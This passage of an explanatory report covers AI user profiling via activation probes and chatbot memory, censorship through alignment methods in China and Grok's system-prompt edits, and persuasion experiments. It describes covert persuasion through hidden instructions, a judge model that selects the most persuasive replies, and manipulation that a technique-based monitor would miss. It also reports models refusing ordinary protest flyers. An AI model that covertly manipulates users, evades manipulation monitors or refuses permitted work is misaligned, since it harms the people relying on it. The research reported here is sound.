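Nobody had asked for that answer, and a user whose writing made the model take them for poor might get a similar one without any steering. Chen and colleagues built a chatbot with a dashboard to expose this kind of bias. The dashboard showed the model's current guess for each attribute, with its confidence as a percentage, and users could correct a guess and get a new answer. The nineteen people who tried it liked seeing the guesses, which helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control. Sixteen were students or researchers,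 so the wider public might react differently.

The dashboard would work just as well if only the company could see it. A travel website could read from it that a customer seemed wealthy and steer the model towards recommending expensive hotels. It could also set the model's picture of every customer to "wealthy" without reading it first. In either case, the customer would see advice that looked ordinary and helpful.

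### Do the probes find more than the words reveal?

An accuracy of 98% does not by itself show that the model has worked out the user's age, because a probe can also score well if the conversation gives the age away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this with a simple classifier that counts short sequences in the text and doesn't use the language model's internals. It scored between 92% and 98% on the four attributes, and the accuracy of every reading probe fell within the classifier's margin of error.

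Garg calls the score from simple inputs, such as wording, the floor, and the best possible score the ceiling. The useful measure is how much of the gap between them the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{R - F}{C - F}$$

where $R$ is the probe's score, $F$ is the floor and $C$ is the ceiling. If a probe scores 97% and wording alone also gives 97%, then $U$ is zero and the probe has added nothing. If wording alone gave only 60%, the same probe would have covered more than 90% of the gap to a perfect score.

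The baseline is so high here because the role-players wrote their conversations to reveal the attribute. A model told to play an elderly user may well mention retirement or grandchildren. Some of the clues also seem to be habits of the particular model that wrote them. When Garg trained the word-counting classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on those from the Llama model, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. The published probe scores don't come from this harder test, so they don't show whether the probes would have done better on it than the classifier did.

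Garg concludes that these scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user's attributes. The probes may have found a real representation of the user or just traces of the wording in the activations. The reanalysis did not test whether the model uses the information. The steering results are separate evidence that it might, but pushing the activations towards "older adult" could also make the model write about older people in general, regardless of its picture of the user.

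Probes in general did better than this in the reanalysis. In one published study, probes trained on comparisons of numbers to recognise true statements scored 97% on Spanish–English translations. A classifier that used only the wording did no better than chance on the translations, so the wording alone doesn't explain the probes' score.

Which explanation of the user probes is right makes little difference to someone worried about profiling. If a person's wording reveals their age and social class, an employer or police force can infer both from the text without access to activations. GPT-4 was already doing this with Reddit profiles in 2023. When the text is enough, a probe's main advantage is that it costs less, and only the company running the model gets the full saving.

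### Guesses from real conversations

Real users are a harder test because they seldom write to reveal who they are. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used about 27,000 real chats and 31,000 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. After each conversation, they had the model answer multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including gender, income, political orientation, emotional state and trust in AI, so they didn't need to know anything about the people who wrote the text. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the options and averaged the resulting probabilities.

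They then looked for the part of the activations that carried these guesses, using two copies of the same model:

1. The first copy reads the conversation. A matrix $A$ compresses its activations $h$ into a much shorter list, $u = Ah$, with only 128 numbers.
2. The second copy never sees the conversation. It gets only a question about the user, and a matrix $B$ adds the short list to its own activations, so that $h'$ becomes $h' + Bu$.
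3. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the second copy gives nearly the same probabilities as the model gave when it could read the conversation.

The second copy has no other information about the conversation, so anything it gets right about the user must have come from those 128 numbers.

The method made steering much more effective in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering through the short list changed the model's answer about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering of the full activations and 13% for a random push. The improvement was smaller in the other two models. Steering also changed answers about attributes the researchers were not targeting 37% of the time on average, so editing a user's apparent gender might also change their apparent income or politics. Editing the user's apparent intent affected how often the model refused harmful requests.

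Holmov and colleagues also give a reason to doubt probes trained on artificial users. They trained some probes on prompts that openly stated an attribute or contained a stereotyped clue to it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on such conversations. The dashboard study's role-played conversations were less crude than these prompts, but its 98% score would probably also drop with real users.

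A probe could score perfectly on this test and still be wrong about people, because the "right answer" is the model's own guess. The probe therefore learns to reproduce the model's mistakes and stereotypes. When the researchers decoded the average of all the users, the result for each of the three models was a European, middle-income, apolitical man. A profile might therefore list a Nigerian woman who asked for help with a spreadsheet as a European man. The models had little confidence in most of these defaults, but a database that kept only the top guess would not record that uncertainty. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse the method to profile users, and say that nobody should use its output to make decisions about individuals.

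Such mistakes make the tool less useful for surveillance, but not for influencing what the model tells people. A travel company that wants its chatbot to recommend expensive hotels only needs the model to respond as if the customer were rich, whether or not they are.

### What ChatGPT writes down

Activations normally disappear once the model has finished its reply. Many chatbots now also have a memory, which stores facts about the user as text and supplies them to the model in later conversations. This memory is a much plainer user model than a set of activations, and people can read it without a probe.

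*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT data from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested it from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it to the study. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them. Judging by phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory", the users had asked for only 4% of these, and ChatGPT had saved the rest unprompted. The researchers could have missed some unusually worded requests, but far too few to change this result.

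About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, most often about what the person wanted. One memory was that a user feared failure, especially in big career decisions. Another was that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little access to doctors and not much money. A salesman or a con artist would find either useful. GPT-4o labelled the memories. It agreed with human labellers 93% of the time on the psychological categories but only 74% of the time on personal data, so the 28% figure is approximate.

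OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asks. Even so, 35% of the participants had health information in their ChatGPT memories.

GPT-4o rated 77% of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased from what the user had written, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some were small inferences. For example, when someone asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Such inferences are more serious when they concern an illness. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where many people use chatbots because doctors are scarce or expensive. They found that ChatGPT's memory tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. Again, more than 95% of the memories were unprompted.

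A memory makes it easier for other people to learn about a user. The 65 participants had written nearly 23,000 messages in the conversations that produced memories, or about 350 each. An investigator could instead read about 32 short notes per person, already selected as likely to matter later. But anyone with the chat logs could make similar notes. Dash and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory, with moderate success, and found that applying these models to every message would reveal even more.

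Users have some protection because they can view and delete the memories ChatGPT saves about them. Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewords a message before the user sends it. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. More than 94% of the reworded messages no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user. Both studies looked at memories that ChatGPT saved one at a time during a conversation. OpenAI has since described a system that builds its memory in the background from many conversations, which could make it harder for users to tell which message led to a memory.

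### What activation monitors could reveal about users

Google already uses probes to look for misuse in Gemini. Adding probes for users' attributes would take very little extra computation. A model with eight billion parameters does roughly eight billion multiplications for each word fragment. A probe on 4,096 activations does 4,096, so 13 probes would increase the computation by less than 0.001%.

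A company could have good reasons to add tools that read a model's picture of its user. For example, a monitor that could distinguish people who defend networks from people who attack them would raise fewer false alarms. A company might also want to know whether a user is a child. But both uses require a guess about the person, and once that guess exists, the company's advertising department or the police may want it too.

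Monitors that translate activations into text, such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, could reveal more, because they aren't limited to a list of attributes. An engineer who uses one to check whether a model is being deceptive might also read that the user seems depressed or is probably a teenager. Unlike the activation it came from, that description is easy to store, search and pass on. The user could not look it up and delete it the way they could with a memory saved by a chatbot.

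The sentence might also be false, as some of the method's explanations are. If it wrongly describes a user as planning to hurt someone, the user may face consequences before anyone finds the mistake. The method's success at finding a model's hidden motive doesn't show how accurate it would be about users.

### How steering breaks down

Steering acts on the model and affects a person only through the text the model writes. To influence someone, it has to change that text while keeping it sensible, and the person has to respond to the change.

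A steered model's text often stops making sense. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to deception, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. As they steered harder, the target behaviour generally became stronger up to a point and then faded, while the coherence of the answers fell from the start. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 and relevance to the question averaged 44, compared with about 88 and about 80 when the researchers told the model how to behave instead. Some of these trials steered the model far too hard, and a careful operator would get better results.

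This may happen because, as $N$ grows, $Nv$ makes up more of $x + Nv$, and the activations for different questions become harder to tell apart. The model then has less information about what the user asked.

Some behaviours were much easier to steer than others. For personality traits, steering scored 91 out of 100 and instructions scored 88. For misaligned behaviours, such as deception and flattery, the scores were 71 and 69. Steering was much worse than instructions at imitating public figures, scoring 51 against 89, probably because imitating Marie Curie, for example, requires facts about her as well as a manner. Manipulation depends a good deal on manner, so steering's weakness at imitation is not reassuring.

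In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards six emotions at different strengths and had 190 people rate the resulting texts. Moderate steering reliably made readers perceive the intended emotion more strongly, and the text stayed easy to understand. The increase was largest for disgust and fear and very small for surprise. Stronger steering made the text harder to follow. The participants only read and rated the texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a frightening answer would change what anyone did.

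Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) tried to measure results as well as tone in *From Passive to Persuasive*, though both sides of their negotiations were language models. They steered the buyer to be more polite and cooperative as it bargained with the seller over second-hand goods. In 515 longer negotiations, the share of the buyer's messages that expressed gratitude rose from 18% to 51%, and the share that was blunt fell from 47% to 21%. Neither the number of agreements nor the price changed significantly.

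The one exception was a larger set of 5,155 negotiations in which the buyer wrote only one message. There, the steered buyer did significantly better on price than the unsteered one, by about 80 cents on a $100 item. A buyer given written instructions to bargain well did about as well as the steered one. There were far fewer of the longer negotiations, so a small effect in them could have gone unnoticed. People might respond to politeness more than the seller model did, or they might find it suspicious.

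### Four weeks with a steered model

In at least one large experiment, people talked to steered models. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

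In the first session, people in the four-week group rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They did not find the warm versions more helpful. Over the month, people with a warm version showed more attachment. They felt about 10 points more understood and were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. The sadness grew with time even as the conversations became less enjoyable. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

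Appeal and attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, and the warmest version put people off somewhat. This resembles the pattern Bas and Novak found, but the cause was probably different. A separate test with 297 people showed that the text stayed coherent at every strength, so people seem to have been reacting to the excessive warmth itself.

People also felt more comfortable telling the warm versions personal things. The difference was only 2.5 points, but it could matter to a company that wants to build profiles, since a friendlier chatbot would collect slightly more about everyone who used it. Letting the model see a person's earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it, which is some evidence that a detailed memory doesn't automatically make a chatbot more appealing.

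The researchers preferred steering to written instructions because they could adjust its strength finely and because participants would find it harder to persuade the model to change its manner. A manipulator might value these advantages too. But a company doesn't need steering to slant its model's answers, since a system prompt or further training is usually simpler and cheaper. Companies are already making their models warmer in other ways. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their Llama model when steered at a little over a quarter of the maximum strength.

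Their experiment changed the model's manner but did not change its picture of the user. The people who tried the dashboard could change that picture, but they did so openly and for themselves. Neither experiment tested how users behave when someone secretly changes it. A traveller who reads that there are no direct flights to Hawaii may well book a connecting one, or may quickly check an airline's website and find that the chatbot was wrong.

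## Controlling what a model tells the public

A company can slant its chatbot's answers without knowing anything about the people who read them. It can remove a subject from the training data, train the model to avoid it, or give the model a hidden instruction. Developers already use all three methods for safety, for example to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb.

In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment methods serve whoever controls them. They quote a common definition of alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, but the methods don't determine whose values those are. A developer who can train a model to refuse questions about nerve gas can use the same kind of training to make it refuse questions about a massacre.

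They worry about governments, which can write rules that models must follow, and about the companies that build the models, which can follow their own interests. In both cases the model works as its owner intends, so this differs from the usual problem in alignment research, where a model pursues goals that nobody wanted it to have.

Ball and Hackemann compare three stages at which someone can intervene. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

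| | Filtering the training data | Training after the base model is built | Controls at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The original training process | The model's weights | The running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Skill needed | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of making a change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
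| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from the text it first trains on. Developers filter this text to remove adult sites, private information and junk. A list of forbidden words or websites is enough to remove most mentions of an event. Removing a point of view is harder and takes a classifier, because people can express the same opinion in many ways.

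A model can't describe an event that was missing from its training data unless later training or the prompt supplies the information. This makes filtering the training data the most thorough form of control. It is also the most expensive, because changing the filter means retraining the model from scratch.

China requires such filtering. Its national standard for chatbots, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025. A company must check a sample from each source, reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter whatever it keeps. The standard also describes a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the standard. Its translators, at Georgetown University, doubt that the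 government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely.

Censorship in one country can also affect models built elsewhere. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China's media’*, reports on a study in *Nature* in which researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80% of the time, the retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original's. After training on 64,000 items, its answers described China as democratic, while the original's described it as an autocracy.

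The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. State media in the training data probably explain part of this gap, but people writing in Chinese may also differ from those writing in English for other reasons, including fear of punishment. The study doesn't show that Beijing set out to influence these models.

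### China's test questions

After initial training, developers teach the model how to behave. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Whoever chooses and instructs these people decides what counts as a good answer. Newer methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, rely more on written principles. These methods are easier to redirect because the developer can edit the principles without collecting new human ratings.

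This stage costs much less than training a model from scratch, and the result stays in the model's weights. It is shallower than filtering because the model usually still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. Someone with the weights can train the behaviour away, and users can sometimes get round it with a prompt known as a jailbreak.

China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe. Companies must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann give these figures, which come from a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024). The newspaper attributed the test-question figure to "people familiar with the matter".

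The published rules call for far fewer questions. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, recommended at least 2,000 test questions and 500 that the model should refuse. The 2025 standard has the same minimums. The smaller numbers are better documented, but both accounts could be right if the regulator privately demands more than the published rules do, or if companies prepare extra questions to be safe.

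The rules also limit how often a model can refuse to answer. Companies must have at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, including questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". In tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. A company therefore can't pass by training its model to avoid Chinese politics altogether. The model has to discuss the political system without saying anything on the prohibited list, which includes harming the national image, and it is hard to see how it could do this honestly.

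None of the surveillance software described earlier clearly used methods from safety research, but the Chinese government has written standard alignment methods into its censorship rules. The Chinese standard tells companies to improve their models with "safety fine-tuning" and names reinforcement learning as a way to fix problems that appear later.

The process is not very precise. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a *Financial Times* report in which an employee of a Hangzhou AI company said that officials tested the company's model and failed it without giving a clear reason. The company guessed at the reason, asked other companies for advice, and passed several months later, on its second attempt. The results are also uneven. When China Media Project asked about the trial of two human rights activists, DeepSeek and GLM-4.5 refused to discuss it, while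 Ernie and Doubao gave detailed answers.

### Disappearing answers and Grok's instructions

Run-time controls don't change the model's weights. The company can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally don't see. It can also use a classifier to check each answer and block some. Activation steering is also a run-time control. A system prompt costs almost nothing, takes no special skill to write, and can change the behaviour of every copy of a chatbot within minutes.

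Lider's *China creates socialist artificial intelligence* (2024) recounts how the *Financial Times* asked the Chinese model Yi-large whether President Xi Jinping was a great leader. The model gave a balanced answer that mentioned critics' views on human rights. The answer then disappeared, and an apology for being unable to help replaced it. An output filter probably removed the answer after the model had produced it, which left users a short time to read it.

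Such filters have a weakness that Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the "authoritarian data problem". A classifier needs examples of the speech it should catch, but people in a repressive country learn not to write it. Censors could partly solve this by having a language model write the examples.

Chinese companies also have to act against users who enter forbidden material. The 2024 rules told them to take measures such as suspending anyone who did so three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set the number but requires it to tell users that the rule exists.

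The best-known case outside China is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Musk has also announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence, and Grok's tone changed soon afterwards. The changes apparently came from edits to its system prompt.

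Ball and Hackemann present the South African claims as a deliberate attempt to promote Musk's politics. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because according to the headline of a *New York Times* report they cite, a change by an employee was to blame. It is clearer that nobody intended all of Grok's later answers. After further changes, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", it praised Hitler, produced other antisemitic answers and denied the Holocaust's death toll. A few words in a system prompt can affect answers on many subjects, and the person who writes them may not know which subjects.

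### Do slanted answers change people's minds?

Grok's remarks about South Africa were easy to notice because nobody had asked about it. Velez and colleagues tested a less noticeable approach. They built a chatbot with web search and voice features and gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week with it.

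One group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups used a normal chatbot. At the end, one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.49 points). In an imaginary referendum on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by one point, a shift that could easily be chance.

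The main difficulty was finding occasions for the chatbot to mention basic income. The researchers chose the topic because it relates to work and money, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested questions to prompt more discussion. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned.

This doesn't fully explain the small effect. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on the people it reached was about

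$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical hidden attempt, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

A company that made its chatbot argue more often would risk losing customers. Even though the mentions were brief, people in the hidden-argument group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

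A slanted chatbot changes people's views more when they have come to discuss the subject. Earlier in the same project, the researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot about social media and randomly chose whether it would be balanced or mostly positive. The positive version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Writing assistants have a similar advantage, because the user has already chosen the topic. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and it affected both what they wrote and the views they reported afterwards.

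Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University extended this to other issues in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while an AI assistant suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, views moved about half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept its suggestions. Most people thought the suggestions were reasonable, and warnings about bias made no meaningful difference.

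The half-point effect is about as large as the one Velez and colleagues got from an open argument, though the questions were different. But the researchers had told people what to write about, and few people write about the death penalty in an ordinary week.

People may be easiest to influence when they are asking about something new to them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans use a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them it might be biased. In one task, people asked about obscure political topics, and four out of five began by asking what the topic was. In another, they divided a city's budget and then discussed it with the model. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. People who noticed the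 bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the study measured views only straight after the conversation.

These experiments all tested what happens when a model adds a slant. Censorship usually works by leaving things out, and its effects are harder to measure. If a chatbot changes the subject when a student asks about 1989, the student may not form a new opinion, but also won't learn that the army killed protesters in Beijing. The small effect of hidden persuasion about basic income is therefore good news about one kind of manipulation, but it is little evidence of how censorship affects people.

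### When is a refusal censorship?

All alignment suppresses or changes some answers, so a refusal doesn't show that anyone has misused the model. Ball and Hackemann propose two tests for misuse. Control is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information. It is also misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see the decision or challenge it.

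The first test easily covers a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Applying it to a refusal to give bomb-making instructions takes some interpretation, since that refusal also limits access to information. The important difference is who the answer would hurt. Bomb instructions could kill people who had no say, whereas an honest account of the massacre mainly harms the reputation of the people responsible for it.

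China's rules combine political censorship with protection from harm. Under the heading "socialist core values", they prohibit inciting people to overthrow the socialist system as well as promoting terrorism and pornography. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, which reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report, notes that foreign researchers often find Chinese chatbots safer than American ones by some measures, such as being less likely to steer people towards self-harm. It makes more sense to judge each refusal than the whole system, because the same training can protect a suicidal teenager and hide a massacre.

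The second test is harder to apply, because most of what a company does serves its own interests. A chatbot that refuses to write libel protects its maker from lawsuits, but it also protects the person it would have libelled. The part about whether users can see and challenge the decision is more useful. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, while a slanted answer or a secret system prompt gives no such sign.

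Neither test handles unintended censorship well. Osmonbekov describes an experiment by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, which gave ten commercial models the same political requests from Australia. On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticize governments in countries with strict speech laws, and 14% for freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of five protest flyers about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Australians are free to print flyers about Xi, and there is no sign that Anthropic wanted to protect him. Training data or general rules about obeying the law may have made the model cautious about such requests. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so the problem is avoidable.

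### Bans, courts and jailbreaks

One objection to Ball and Hackemann is that governments don't need alignment methods to censor AI, because they can ban the models they dislike. China already keeps out most major American models. Ball and Hackemann mention this objection but don't answer it directly.

China bans foreign models and also controls its own. A government that relied only on bans would have to give up the technology, whereas alignment methods let it keep a useful chatbot that rarely criticises it. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) predicted that political controls would hold Chinese companies back, but by late 2025 their models were scoring well in international rankings while still censoring their answers.

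Another objection is that courts and constitutions protect people in democracies. The European Union, for example, has laws against some forms of manipulation by AI. Ball and Hackemann reply that such laws work only where courts are independent and regulators can find out what a model has been trained to do, which is especially hard with foreign models. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably stop the government from ordering a company to censor its chatbot. But it may also protect a company that chooses to slant its chatbot, because the slant could count as the company's speech. The legal protection is therefore much stronger against governments than against companies.

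Ball and Hackemann recommend audits and competition between models. They oppose ending alignment research because badly aligned chatbots have been linked to suicides and could help terrorists. Some people would go further than Ball and Hackemann and end it altogether. They argue that adults should be able to ask for any information they want, and that jailbreaks safeguard freedom, much like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship.

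It is right to reject a halt to this research, but the risk that work on jailbreaks will help censors deserves more weight. Censors had keyword filters long before chatbots, and people found ways round them. Censors lacked a system that could talk freely about politics and still keep to the official line when a determined user tried to trick it. Research on resisting jailbreaks aims at this kind of reliability, and a method that stops a model from giving out a recipe for nerve gas could also stop it from talking about Tiananmen Square.

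## Persuasion tests as a guide to persuading people

The experiment with hidden arguments about basic income was a persuasion evaluation, and so were most of the other experiments on slanted chatbots. These evaluations are run on people, so an advertiser or a government can use the findings straight away. They also produce thousands of conversations, each labelled with how far it moved someone's opinion, which developers can use to train a more persuasive model.

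### How a persuasion test works

Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then divide them into groups at random. One group talks to a model that has instructions to argue for a particular view, while a control group might chat with a model about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings:

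$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{persuasion}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

If the averages are 62 and 52, the effect is 10 percentage points. The control group is needed because people often give a slightly different answer the second time even when nobody has tried to persuade them.

A model's measured persuasive effect is smaller when the control group reads a persuasive leaflet than when it has a chat about gardening, so results from different studies are hard to compare. People may also say they agree just to please the researchers, so some tests check whether they will sign something or give up money.

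### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering three subjects in each of three countries. Some participants discussed a public policy, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in pounds or rupees) between a safer fund and a riskier one, or chose between two food supplements, such as a fast-acting sleep tablet that left some users groggy and a slower, gentler one.

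The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three sources of information:

- a model with a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to choose the riskier fund, and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques
- a model with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive the participant or make things up
- a set of cards that favoured one option, with no AI involved

Participants could then act on their final view by giving part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group, staking $1 on their investment strategy, or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

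The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Switched" means someone started on the other side and ended up on the side the model or the cards favoured.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
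| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The study itself reports odds ratios, which can sound more dramatic. In the finance experiments, 327 people switched and 175 didn't after talking to the model that had instructions to manipulate, compared with 153 and 282 after reading the cards. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{327/175}{153/282} \approx 3.4$$

This means that the odds of switching were 3.4 times as high, although the share of people who switched less than doubled.

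The model was very persuasive about investments and fairly persuasive about policy. On health, it was more persuasive than the cards only when instructed to manipulate. The health cards looked like customer reviews and worked unusually well, and participants found the model repetitive on this subject, so the result doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

The model changed people's opinions more than their willingness to commit money. It made them significantly more likely to commit money only in finance, and even then participants staked their bonus on whichever strategy they had ended up with. Staking the bonus shows confidence in that strategy, which may not have been the one the model promoted.

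Instructions to manipulate made surprisingly little difference to how well the model persuaded people. In the policy experiments, another model checked each reply for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model explicitly told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. But the two versions were about equally good at changing people's views on policy. Across all three subjects, the instructions had a significant effect in only three of twelve comparisons.

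People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. A manipulator could still use them as a rough guide to what to try first.

A company could give its chatbot a hidden goal, tell it to be honest, and still change nearly as many minds as it would by telling the chatbot to manipulate people. A behavioural classifier built to catch manipulation by looking for threats and guilt trips would miss most of this influence. Results for participants in India also differed significantly from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so neither a safety team nor a manipulator can assume that what works in one country will work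 in another.

### Training a model on what worked

The clearest test of whether such data can make a model more persuasive comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They then used records of the earlier conversations to improve the models in two ways.

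The first was imitation. They trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which produced no significant gain.

The second was to train a judge:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o, along with how much each participant's opinion had changed.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict this change from the conversation so far.
3. Each time the persuading model was about to reply, they had it write at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that the judge scored highest.

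If $c$ is the conversation so far, $r_1$ to $r_{12}$ are the possible replies and $R$ is the judge's prediction, the participant sees

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r_i} R(c, r_i)$$

The judge resembles the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it predicts which answers will change people's minds instead of which ones people will prefer.

The judge added 2.3 percentage points to the effect of open models. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the judge was also a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system could not have run on the laptop. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their 12 replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

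| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using the judge with open models | 2.3 |
| Using the judge with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power for initial training | 1.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
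| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

A sentence in the prompt therefore increased persuasion as much as the judge did, and a routine update to GPT-4o increased it more than either. Someone who wants a persuasive model can get most of the effect by using a recent one and asking it for plenty of facts.

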